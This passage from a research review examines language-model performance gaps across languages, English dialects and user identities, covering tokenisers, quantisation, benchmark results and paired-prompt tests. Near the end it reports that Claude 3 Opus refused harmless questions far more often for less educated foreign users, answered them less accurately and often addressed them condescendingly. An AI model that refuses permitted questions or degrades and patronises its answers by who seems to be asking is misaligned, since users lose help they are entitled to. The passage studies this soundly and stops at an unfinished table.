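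A low premium can also mean that a tokeniser is inefficient in English. Serval found that the tokeniser of the current Claude models (2026) has a middling French premium of 1.45 but splits all text into small pieces. It turned the English articles into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenisers produced 52,000 to 54,000. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) therefore divides every count by GPT-4o's count for English. Hindi takes 1.57 times that count with GPT-4o's tokeniser and 1.15 times with one of the new ones, so a large premium for Hindi is avoidable.

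Controlled experiments show that the mix of training text is one cause of the premium. Serval trained tokenisers that differed only in their proportions of French and English training text. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

Some differences between languages would remain even with equal data. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely between languages. Part of the cause is that most tokenisers do not let a token cross a space, and languages differ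 in how many spaces they use. Allowing tokens to span several words reduced both the differences and the overall token counts.

### Cost and usable context

Developers charge for most commercial models by the token, so at a fixed price, a premium of 1.5 makes the same request 50% more expensive. The premium also reduces how much fits into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Roy and colleagues measured a premium of 1.56 for Bengali programming lessons with GPT-4o's tokeniser, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Bengali content as

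128,000 / 1.56 ≈ 82,000 tokens

of English. A tutoring system would have to drop earlier parts of a Bengali conversation sooner. It might then give worse answers, but Roy and colleagues counted tokens and did not test this.

Long conversations widen the gap in absolute terms. If each turn adds k tokens and the software sends the whole history again every time, the total after n turns is

k · (1 + 2 + … + n) = k · n(n + 1) / 2

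With 5,000 English tokens per turn and a premium of 1.41, a French conversation uses about 113,000 more tokens than an English one over 10 turns and 430,000 more over 20. The cost ratio stays at 1.41 unless the price per token changes with length. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, the French conversation reached that point at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. Developers can avoid much of this cost by storing the history instead of paying to process it again.

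### What the tokeniser does to learning

Languages that need more tokens to express the same content also tend to get less accurate answers. Serval cites a study that found this across 16 African languages, and *The Token Tax* (2025) fits similar regressions of accuracy on tokens per word for ten models. But these languages also have little training text, so the correlation cannot show that the tokeniser causes the lower accuracy.

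Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the effect directly. They trained models with 1.27 billion parameters and 54 different tokenisers on the same 31 languages, keeping the design and the training data fixed. Their measure was bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A lower score per byte means better prediction. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable across tokenisers on the same language.

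Changing the tokeniser altered the results for every language by more than random variation in training did, and languages with less training text were generally the most sensitive. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training data made prediction worse for that language, and this was true of all 31 languages. When the researchers extended the tokeniser's training data from six languages to all 31, prediction improved for 30 of them, while English changed by less than the random variation.

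Giving small languages a larger share of the tokeniser's training text can make the model worse at predicting them. In five comparisons, equal shares for the 30 languages other than English made average prediction worse for the 15 smallest. In another test, Meister and colleagues gave the largest shares to the languages with the least model-training data. Tamil received the largest share, and its prediction worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language. When no document was repeated in the model's training, prediction for Tamil worsened by about half as much. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the extra tokens meant, but they have established this cause less firmly than the result itself, which was well controlled.

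Splitting text into fewer tokens does not guarantee that a model learns better. A tokeniser that uses fewer tokens also lets a model see more text for the same number of training tokens. After Meister and colleagues adjusted for this, the link between fewer tokens and better prediction remained significant in only one of four estimates. Their models are small, so the size of these effects in commercial systems is unknown.

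### Pretraining and the training that follows

Pretraining tends to leave models worse at languages with less text. Chen and Jumelet tested pretrained models on MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other has a single wrong inflection, as in "the system acts" and "the system act". A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65% in those with the least. The link between text and accuracy is a correlation, though scarcity of text is a likely cause of the gap. Pretrained models also tend to predict dialect text less well than standard text.

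Most of the example instructions and preference data that developers use after pretraining are in widely used languages. Chen and Jumelet compared models before and after this later training in six families: Llama 3 (2024), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 (2025), and Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and TinyAya (2026). The table shows averages across the largest model they tested from each family. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the loss in score divided by how far the base model scored above chance.

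| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before (% right) | After (% right) | Loss (points) | Loss relative to ability above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 | 3.34 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 | 3.92 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 | 4.21 | 13% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 | 2.78 | 18% |

Accuracy fell in every tier. Languages with little text lost the most only by the relative measure in the last column, and they lost the least in percentage points. The relative measure makes sense because a model at 65% accuracy has much less ability to lose than one at 98%. However, it is less stable, since a small denominator magnifies small changes.

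Chen and Jumelet therefore also compared individual sentence pairs that the base model got right with the same margin between the two probabilities. In every family, the odds that later training turned the answer wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest. Some of this difference may still be chance, because a model that is close to guessing gets many answers right by luck, and any further training will overturn some of those answers while correcting some wrong ones. The lowest tier also includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so it is a poor proxy for people who use chatbots.

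MultiBLiMP tests agreement between a verb or participle and its subject. It does not measure whether a model understands a question, answers it truthfully or writes a useful reply. The result also depends on how the models are tested. When the researchers had the models say which sentence was correct, average accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% before the later training to 69.6% after it. The main comparison also scored base models on plain text and finished models on text in a chat format, and this difference may account for some of the loss in accuracy.

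The comparison shows that the finished models did worse on this test, but not why. The relative loss ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya to 30.9% for Gemma 4, and the developers have not disclosed their training methods. A controlled experiment would apply different training methods to the same base model. The role of preference data is even more speculative. Raters who don't know a dialect may favour worse answers to questions written in it, and preference training may lower answer quality for less educated users.

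### Compression

A model's parameters are usually stored as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, a model with 3 billion parameters shrinks from about 6 gigabytes to 1.5. Rounding introduces small errors throughout the model. Researchers can measure their effect by testing the same model before and after quantisation, so the evidence on the effects of compression is mostly experimental.

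Compression often harms language models more in other languages than in English. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) compressed two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by rounding their weights to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Corrections trained for each language closed 70–83% of the perplexity gap for non-Latin scripts, but only 17–28% of the accuracy gap on a multilingual knowledge test. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much compression reduces accuracy.

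Milder rounding of a model's weights does less damage. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested five models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 55 languages. When weights were rounded to 4 bits, translation quality often held up for large models and well-resourced languages. Lower-resource languages lost significantly more quality, especially at 2 bits.

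The compression method also matters. Many methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to decide which parameters need the most precision. If that sample is in English, the rounding may keep the precision that English needs but lose precision that other languages need. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared English, non-English and mixed samples on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (both 2024), and found modest but consistent benefits from choosing the languages well. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that k-quantisation, a common method for files in the GGUF format, harms other languages no more than English, even with English calibration data. This fits Marie and Fujita's finding that GGUF versions were the most consistent of the four methods they compared. Heavy compression therefore risks harming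 smaller languages, but a developer can reduce that risk by choosing a gentler method.

Compression and tokenisation can disadvantage the same people. Schools with poor internet connections may depend on small, compressed models that run offline. Roy and colleagues found that the tokenisers of two such open models, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023), produced about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali lessons as for English ones. GPT-4o's tokeniser produced 1.56 times as many. Running a model locally removes the charge per token, but the longer input still takes more memory and time.

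## How large are the gaps across dialects and languages?

Recent commercial models usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy when a question is in a dialect of English rather than standard English, though they can lose much more on tasks that require tools. The gaps vary far more across languages. On medical questions, the best commercial models do only slightly worse in languages with little available text, while many open models lose 20 points or more in the hardest ones. The tests can create or hide part of a gap, because most of their dialect questions are generated by rules or models and most of their multilingual questions are translations.

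### Benchmark questions in English dialects

Few benchmarks exist in dialect, so researchers usually rewrite standard English questions and compare a model's answers to the two versions. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for six dialects in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies documented grammatical rules. One rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying". Pan and colleagues left the answer options and reading passages in standard English.

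They tested three models on BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the dialects.

| Test and model | Standard English (% right) | African-American | Indian | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B (2023) | 85.4 | −2.8 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o mini (2024) | 87.7 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
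| SciQ, GPT-4o mini | 97.7 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B (2024) | 34.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a drop of up to 20%, because it counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, for example, Singaporean wording caused Gemma 2B to miss 21.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its overall accuracy did not change. The published counts imply that about 855 right answers became wrong and about as many wrong answers became right. Chance probably explains much of this change, since Gemma scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

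Another comparison in the paper exaggerates a gap because its two scores cover different sets of questions. On the 6,772 MMLU questions that the rules changed, GPT-4o mini scored 66.5% in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a loss of about one point. The loss appears to be 6.1 points in the paper because the standard English score there covers all 11,672 questions.

Pan and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each dialect was by computing its perplexity under a model trained on FineWeb, a public text collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. For the science questions, average perplexity was about 47 in standard English, 94 in Chicano English, 241 in African-American English, 493 in Indian English and 1,196 in Singaporean English. Accuracy losses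 followed roughly the same order. But GPT-4o mini still answered 96.1% of the Singaporean science questions correctly, so a model can assign the wording a very low probability and still understand it.

A few grammatical rules accounted for much of the loss. Replacing "there" with "it" in questions such as "How many kcal are there in one gram of ethanol?" reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule applied. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" to "can you drive with a beer in texas", but "yes" when "y'all" replaced "you". The effects of rules can also compound. On 4,452 questions to which three rules of Singaporean English applied, each rule alone reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the three together reduced it by 2.0.

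### Larger losses, and some gains

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found losses several times larger. The researchers used a language model to rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic problems in African-American English, following 11 grammatical features. They then tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 using step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points in science and mathematics, 11.0 in social science, 10.3 in the humanities and 3.8 in logic. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. The paper's text gives drops of 15.5% for social science and 18.2% for the humanities, but these don't match its table if read as percentage points.

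The rewriting method may explain much of the difference from the MMLU losses that Pan and colleagues found. Native speakers rated the rewritten sentences 8.0 out of 10 for realism, so the text seems plausible as dialect. But when Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, they found 93.7% semantic equivalence. If this means 6.3% of the questions had changed meaning, that could account for up to about 6 points of the loss.

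The models also answered less consistently in dialect. When the researchers asked 100 questions ten times each, GPT-4 averaged 88% accuracy in standard English and 76% in African-American English, where its answers to the same question also varied more. Its explanations were easier to read when the question was in dialect, which may be a sign of oversimplification but is not an error in itself. A prompt that combined several instructions, including one to recognise the dialect, reduced GPT-4's accuracy gap on MMLU from 10.7 points to 4.8.

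In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 12 datasets in five dialects, guided by three examples per dialect. They deliberately made the benchmark harder by discarding rewrites that were too similar to the original. They tested five models from 2024. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in African-American and standard English, first for direct answers and then for step-by-step reasoning.

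| Task | Direct, dialect (% right) | Direct, standard (% right) | Step by step, dialect (% right) | Step by step, standard (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.9 | 89.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 62.3 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 74.2 |
| Pronoun reference (WSC) | 54.8 | 81.7 | 51.6 | 88.4 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.3 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 91.9 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 74.3 |

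Step-by-step reasoning shrank the mathematics gap from 29 points to 6 but left the logic gap almost unchanged. Results on the pronoun task, which asks which noun a pronoun refers to, need more caution. DeepSeek scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Rewriting these sentences can also easily change the words that determine the answer, so some questions may no longer have a correct answer.

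When DeepSeek reasoned step by step on the programming task, it scored 12 points higher in dialect than in standard English, because its standard English score fell from 85.9% to 74.3% while its dialect score hardly changed. Something about the prompt or the scoring seems to have lowered the standard English result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows a similar reversal on this task, scoring 86.9% in Chicano English and 74.2% in standard English.

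GPT-4o mini also scored higher on school mathematics in Indian English (92.1%) than in standard English (88.9%). The similarity filter had removed 56.5% of the Indian English versions, and the remaining questions may have been easier. The filter left even fewer examples for HumanEval, a programming test, with only 26 of 164 tasks in African-American English. DeepSeek solved 24 of them, so one more or one fewer correct solution would have changed its score by almost 4 points.

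### Where an email assistant goes wrong

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that search a person's email and act on it. The researchers used Multi-VALUE to rewrite requests in four varieties of English, keeping names, numbers and the expected result fixed. In the first of three tests, software retrieved five emails from an archive and the model answered a question from them. The other two tests required the model to call tools, for example to send an email. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Terra (2026), with changes in percentage points.

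| Variety of English | Archive questions | Tool use in conversations | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (% successful) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

All four losses on archive questions were statistically significant, as were the Indian and Singaporean losses on tool use and the Singaporean loss on office tasks. These tests had no correction for multiple comparisons, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance. The four archive losses are more convincing together because they were similar in size.

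On archive questions, averaged over the four varieties, the software retrieved the right email 0.9 points less often, but accuracy fell by 3.0 points. Most of the loss therefore arose after retrieval, when the model had the right email but misread the request or gave an answer that the email did not support. A better search engine would not fix those errors. By contrast, padding a request with irrelevant chatter caused a loss of 26 points with keyword search, because the right email often dropped out of the top five results. Replacing keyword search with a learned method reduced that loss to 3 points.

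The study does not show in the same way where the dialect losses arise in the two tool-using tests. In those tests, requests that only hinted at what the user wanted caused larger losses than any dialect, 22.4 points on conversations and 10.7 on office tasks, mainly because the model omitted required actions. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest scores in the original wording, but it had significant losses in six of eight dialect comparisons on the archive and conversation tests, compared with four for GPT-5.4 mini (2026) and none for Kimi K2.6 (2026).

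### Artificial dialect and real speakers

The main objection to all four studies is that programs or language models wrote the dialect inputs. Chen and colleagues set the density of dialect features to the highest attested level, which they call a deliberate worst case. Multi-VALUE also applies uncommon rules more often than speakers do, to make the test harder. Many people who speak a dialect use fewer of its features in writing, especially when they type a question into a computer. Several features together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so dense artificial text may overstate the harm to a typical user.

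Artificial text can also understate the problem. Grammatical rules do not reproduce a speaker's slang, spelling or typing errors, and a model asked to write dialect may produce text that other models handle well. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models lost more accuracy on African-American English written by people than on text generated by Multi-VALUE's rules. This is the most direct evidence on whether rule-based tests exaggerate the gaps, and it suggests that they do not always do so.

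Human-written benchmarks such as ReDial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, consist of people's translations of existing test questions. These translations are closer to real use than rule-based text, but the translators know they are supposed to produce dialect. Messages that speakers write unprompted would be better evidence of how large the gaps are in practice, but they are harder to use in a controlled test because they have no matching standard English version. Comparing them with other users' messages would mix the effect of dialect with differences in what people ask about.

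### Medical questions in nine languages

Text in another language differs much more from standard English than dialect text does, so performance can drop further. One of the most careful recent tests is *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which contains the same 1,000 medical examples in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. In about 600 examples, the model chooses an answer or decides how two statements are related, and in the rest it writes an answer.

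The researchers tested 14 models on the fixed-answer examples, counting two settings of Qwen3-32B separately. Average accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

These averages combine very different models. The next table compares accuracy in the six higher-resource languages (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) with accuracy in the three the study classes as lower-resource (Thai, Swahili and Zulu).

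| Model | Higher-resource minus lower-resource accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 (all 2026), o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash (both 2025) | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 9.7 |
| Three medical models | 13.6 to 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning (2025) | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 26.8 |

A model's overall score is a poor guide to its gap. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen's gap was nearly three times as large. Medical training did not close the gap, perhaps because more medical text in well-covered languages does little to improve a model's Zulu.

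The five commercial models scored between 79% and 84% in the lower-resource languages, while no open or medical model exceeded 60%. This difference may come from the models' age or size rather than their openness. The commercial models are mostly newer and probably larger, and the study included no open model from 2026.

Including Thai also makes the lower-resource gap look smaller. Languages are classified by how much text and labelled data they have, but the models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese. Averaged over all 14 models, the loss against English is 16.7 points for Thai, Swahili and Zulu together, and 22.2 points for Swahili and Zulu alone. A model with an average gap of 5 points across the three languages could still have a much larger loss in Zulu.

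### Written medical answers

Written answers followed a similar pattern. Another language model graded ten models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, agreement with medical consensus and safety. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.35 points lower in the lower-resource languages. The table shows averages over the ten models.

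| Language | Average loss against English (points out of 5) | Answers graded below 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3 |
| Thai | 0.36 | 22.8 |
| Swahili | 0.94 | 47.2 |
| Zulu | 1.26 | 59.7 |

The most common faults in Swahili and Zulu answers concerned language. In Zulu, 64.2% of answers had problems with medical terms, 52.7% seriously lacked fluency, and 30.9% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Low safety grades were less common, at 22.5% of Zulu answers and 16.6% of Swahili ones. Content moderation and protective behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, can also be weaker in lower-resource languages.

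The grades are less reliable than the accuracy figures. The researchers compared the model's grades with those of medical experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, using 45 answers per language. Agreement was good in Thai, but in Japanese the model's average grade was 0.76 points below the experts'. The average loss against English was at most 0.27 points in any of the higher-resource languages, so the apparent loss in Japanese could come entirely from the grader. The check did not cover Swahili or Zulu, the languages a grading model may understand least well.

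### How translation errors create false gaps

A translation can introduce errors that look like failures of the model. Suppose that a model can answer 85% of questions correctly in both English and Swahili, but the translator has garbled 5% of the Swahili questions so badly that the model gets them wrong. Its Swahili score is then

0.95 × 85% ≈ 81%

and a gap of about four points appears, although the model handles properly written questions equally well. An error can also have the opposite effect, for example if a literal translation keeps an English medical term that the model recognises more easily than the local one.

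The *HealMed* researchers measured this effect by testing models on both the original machine translations and the experts' revisions. They also corrected for changes in English, where the wording had stayed the same:

adjusted shift = (revised score − machine-translated score) − change in the English score

After revision, scores on the fixed-answer examples moved up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. For example, accuracy on one set of clinical statements rose by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili. For written answers, the revised versions scored lower in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though the differences were small. One possible reason is that the grading model gave higher scores to the literal wording of the machine translations.

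These shifts probably overstate the effect of translation. Each language had only about 100 examples per dataset, and averaging the sizes of the shifts counts random changes in either direction as effects. The experts had rated the machine translations at least 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy on average in every language, and they changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, although correcting a single medical term can change an answer.

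Translation errors alone cannot explain the 28.9-point loss in Zulu. They matter more for smaller gaps, such as the roughly 6-point average losses in Thai, Japanese and Chinese, because unreviewed machine translation in a test could create or hide a gap of that size.

### Round-trip translation

Scores on benchmarks that translate knowledge or mathematics questions may also reflect knowledge or mathematical skill more than command of a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of three open model families on MT-AIME24, a multilingual mathematics test. The versions' ranking correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on a similar English test, but at −0.09 with users' ratings of their multilingual answers on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers also read one model's wrong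 answers and found that most came from faulty reasoning and few from misunderstanding the translated question.

They propose round-trip translation instead. A model translates an English text into another language, or through several in sequence, and then back into English. A second model compares the two English texts and deducts points for lost or changed meaning. This requires no reference translation and no judge who knows the other language. On their benchmark, leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 on sequences of low-resource ones. Translations that score under 80 should normally go to a person for review. But errors can build up over a sequence, so a score below 50 does not measure the quality of a single translation.

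Scores on the new benchmark correlated at 0.94 with the users' ratings. This is encouraging, but it comes from six model versions and seven widely used languages, so the method still needs the same check on low-resource languages. A model could also do well on the round trip even if the translation in between is poor. For example, it might produce stilted Zulu that a Zulu speaker would struggle to read, then convert it back into perfect English.

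### Whether the gaps are narrowing

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) also uses round-trip translation, and tests 53 models in 30 languages. The researchers work for RWS TrainAI, a company that sells language services for AI. Three models from different developers graded the translations, and the researchers checked these grades against those of professional annotators. Translation quality correlated closely with the amount of web text in each language (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). Quality was much lower in low-resource languages, but the gap shrank with successive model releases.

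A model can translate well and still judge grammar unreliably. Burkert and colleagues also asked models whether sentences were grammatical, using examples that linguists had written and selected for difficulty. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 means no relation to the correct answers and 1 means perfect judgement. The models mostly made mistakes by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Because the examples were chosen to be hard, the result does not show how often models misjudge ordinary text.

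A gap can also narrow partly because the best scores have little room to rise, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 98% in a well-resourced language and from 60% to 80% in a smaller one. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 18. Both groups are better off, but speakers of the smaller language now get 10 times as many wrong answers as speakers of the larger one, up from 8 times. Harder tasks, on which even English scores are well below 100%, leave more room for differences to appear.

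*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on web tasks, using six websites, including a shop and a railway ticketing site, built with identical functions in five languages. A model had to find information or complete a task by following links and filling in forms. Software checked the final answer or the state of the site's database. The table gives results for 450 text tasks in each language, with losses in percentage points.

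| Model | English (% successful) | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 64.2 | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 52.9 | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |

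Most of these losses are larger than those of the five commercial models on the medical questions. They also did not shrink steadily from one release to the next. The average loss over the four languages was 10.0 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12.6 for the newer GPT-6 Luna, though chance could explain this difference. None of the three commercial models is its developer's strongest, so the leading systems could have smaller gaps.

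Part of the explanation may be that web tasks require many correct steps in a row. In one Bengali shopping task, the model searched for the right product but skipped the price filter and chose an item that was too expensive. If a task has ten steps and a model completes each one correctly 99.5% of the time in English and 98.5% in another language, its success rates are

English: 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%

Other language: 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86%

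A one-point difference per step grows to nine points over the whole task. A language gap barely visible on single questions could therefore become substantial when people ask a model to book a ticket or apply for a government service in their own language.

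## Do models answer worse depending on who seems to be asking?

Some models have answered the same question less accurately when the prompt described the person asking as foreign and poorly educated. The strongest evidence concerns Claude 3 Opus (2024), and the most similar tests of newer models found smaller drops in accuracy on most question sets. Nearly all these tests use invented people, so it is uncertain how often real users get worse answers.

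### The paired prompt test

In a paired prompt test, the tester changes one detail of a prompt and compares the answers. To study the effect of the user's identity, the tester changes only a cue about the user, such as a name, a job or a short biography. The question stays the same, so differences in what people ask about cannot affect the result.

Models can vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the tester has to show that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, once with biography A and once with biography B. It gets 840 right with both, 60 only with A, 30 only with B, and 70 with neither, so its accuracy is 90% with A and 87% with B. If the biography made no difference, the 90 questions with one right and one wrong answer would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of

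√90 / 2 ≈ 4.7

The actual split of 60 to 30 is 15 questions, or 3.2 standard deviations, away from even, so chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test is based on this comparison. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a difference of only 2.1 standard errors, because it doesn't account for most questions being equally easy or hard with both biographies.

A difference in answers shows that the text of the biography changed them, but not which feature of the text was responsible. It also doesn't show that real members of the group get worse answers, since they may never describe themselves that way. Without known correct answers, it can't show that either set of answers is worse. Finding no difference is inconclusive too, because the model may not have picked up the cue about the user's group.

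The choice of comparison also affects the result. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models from 2025 and 2026 harmless medical questions, either anonymously or as a patient, a physician or a researcher. Stating any of these identities made the answers about 45% longer. A tester who compared only the physician with the anonymous user might have concluded that the models favour physicians. Comparing two descriptions that differ in a single trait is safer.

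### Short biographies and exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024; published in 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference) tested GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B (both 2024) with paired prompts. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions, and SciQ, which supplied 1,000 science exam questions. Each question appeared either alone or after a short biography.

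The main biographies described four people: a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston; an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English was "not so perfect"; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than when given no biography. On SciQ, the drops in accuracy were clear for Claude, weaker for Llama 3, and too small to be statistically significant for GPT-4. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who was both a non-native speaker and less educated.

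Claude also refused more questions from less educated foreign users, averaging 10.9% over both tests, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% for every type of user. Claude declined to tell a less educated foreign user on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for others. Reading the refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

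The four biographies differ in much more than schooling. For instance, the neuroscientist plays the violin and Jimmy mends old cars. The researchers therefore also wrote matched biographies, with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different education levels, for one user in the United States and one in Iran. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
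|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Low education reduced Claude's SciQ accuracy by 2.4 points when the user was American and by 25.5 points when the user was Iranian. Testing education and nationality separately would have hidden most of this loss. Education changed GPT-4's accuracy by less than a point. Llama 3 lost accuracy on SciQ with every biography and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so low education cannot be the main reason for its losses.

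### Conjectured causes and caricatured users

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes, training data and preference training. Native speakers tend to judge non-native speakers less intelligent and trustworthy, and a model may learn this prejudice from its training data. In preference training, raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs, which could teach a model to give less educated users less accurate answers. Preference training might also teach a model to withhold an answer that seems likely to mislead the user. This would explain Claude's refusals better than the raters' bias toward their own beliefs does.

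The study tests neither cause. A first step would be to give one model the same biographies before and after preference training. If the gap appeared only afterwards, training data alone could not explain it.

The study's main limitation is its biographies. Language models wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that such models caricature people, which may exaggerate the results. People also rarely describe their lives before asking a science question, although a chatbot's memory feature can add personal details without the user typing them. The study covered only English questions and a few countries, which the researchers chose because they expected differences.

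### Tests of later models

The closest later test is *Who's Asking?* by Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), which placed descriptions of users before factual questions. Some descriptions were random and unrelated to the question. The table shows the effect of these random descriptions on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

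| Model | TriviaQA, no description (% right) | TriviaQA, unrelated description (% right) | PubMedQA, no description (% right) | PubMedQA, unrelated description (% right) |
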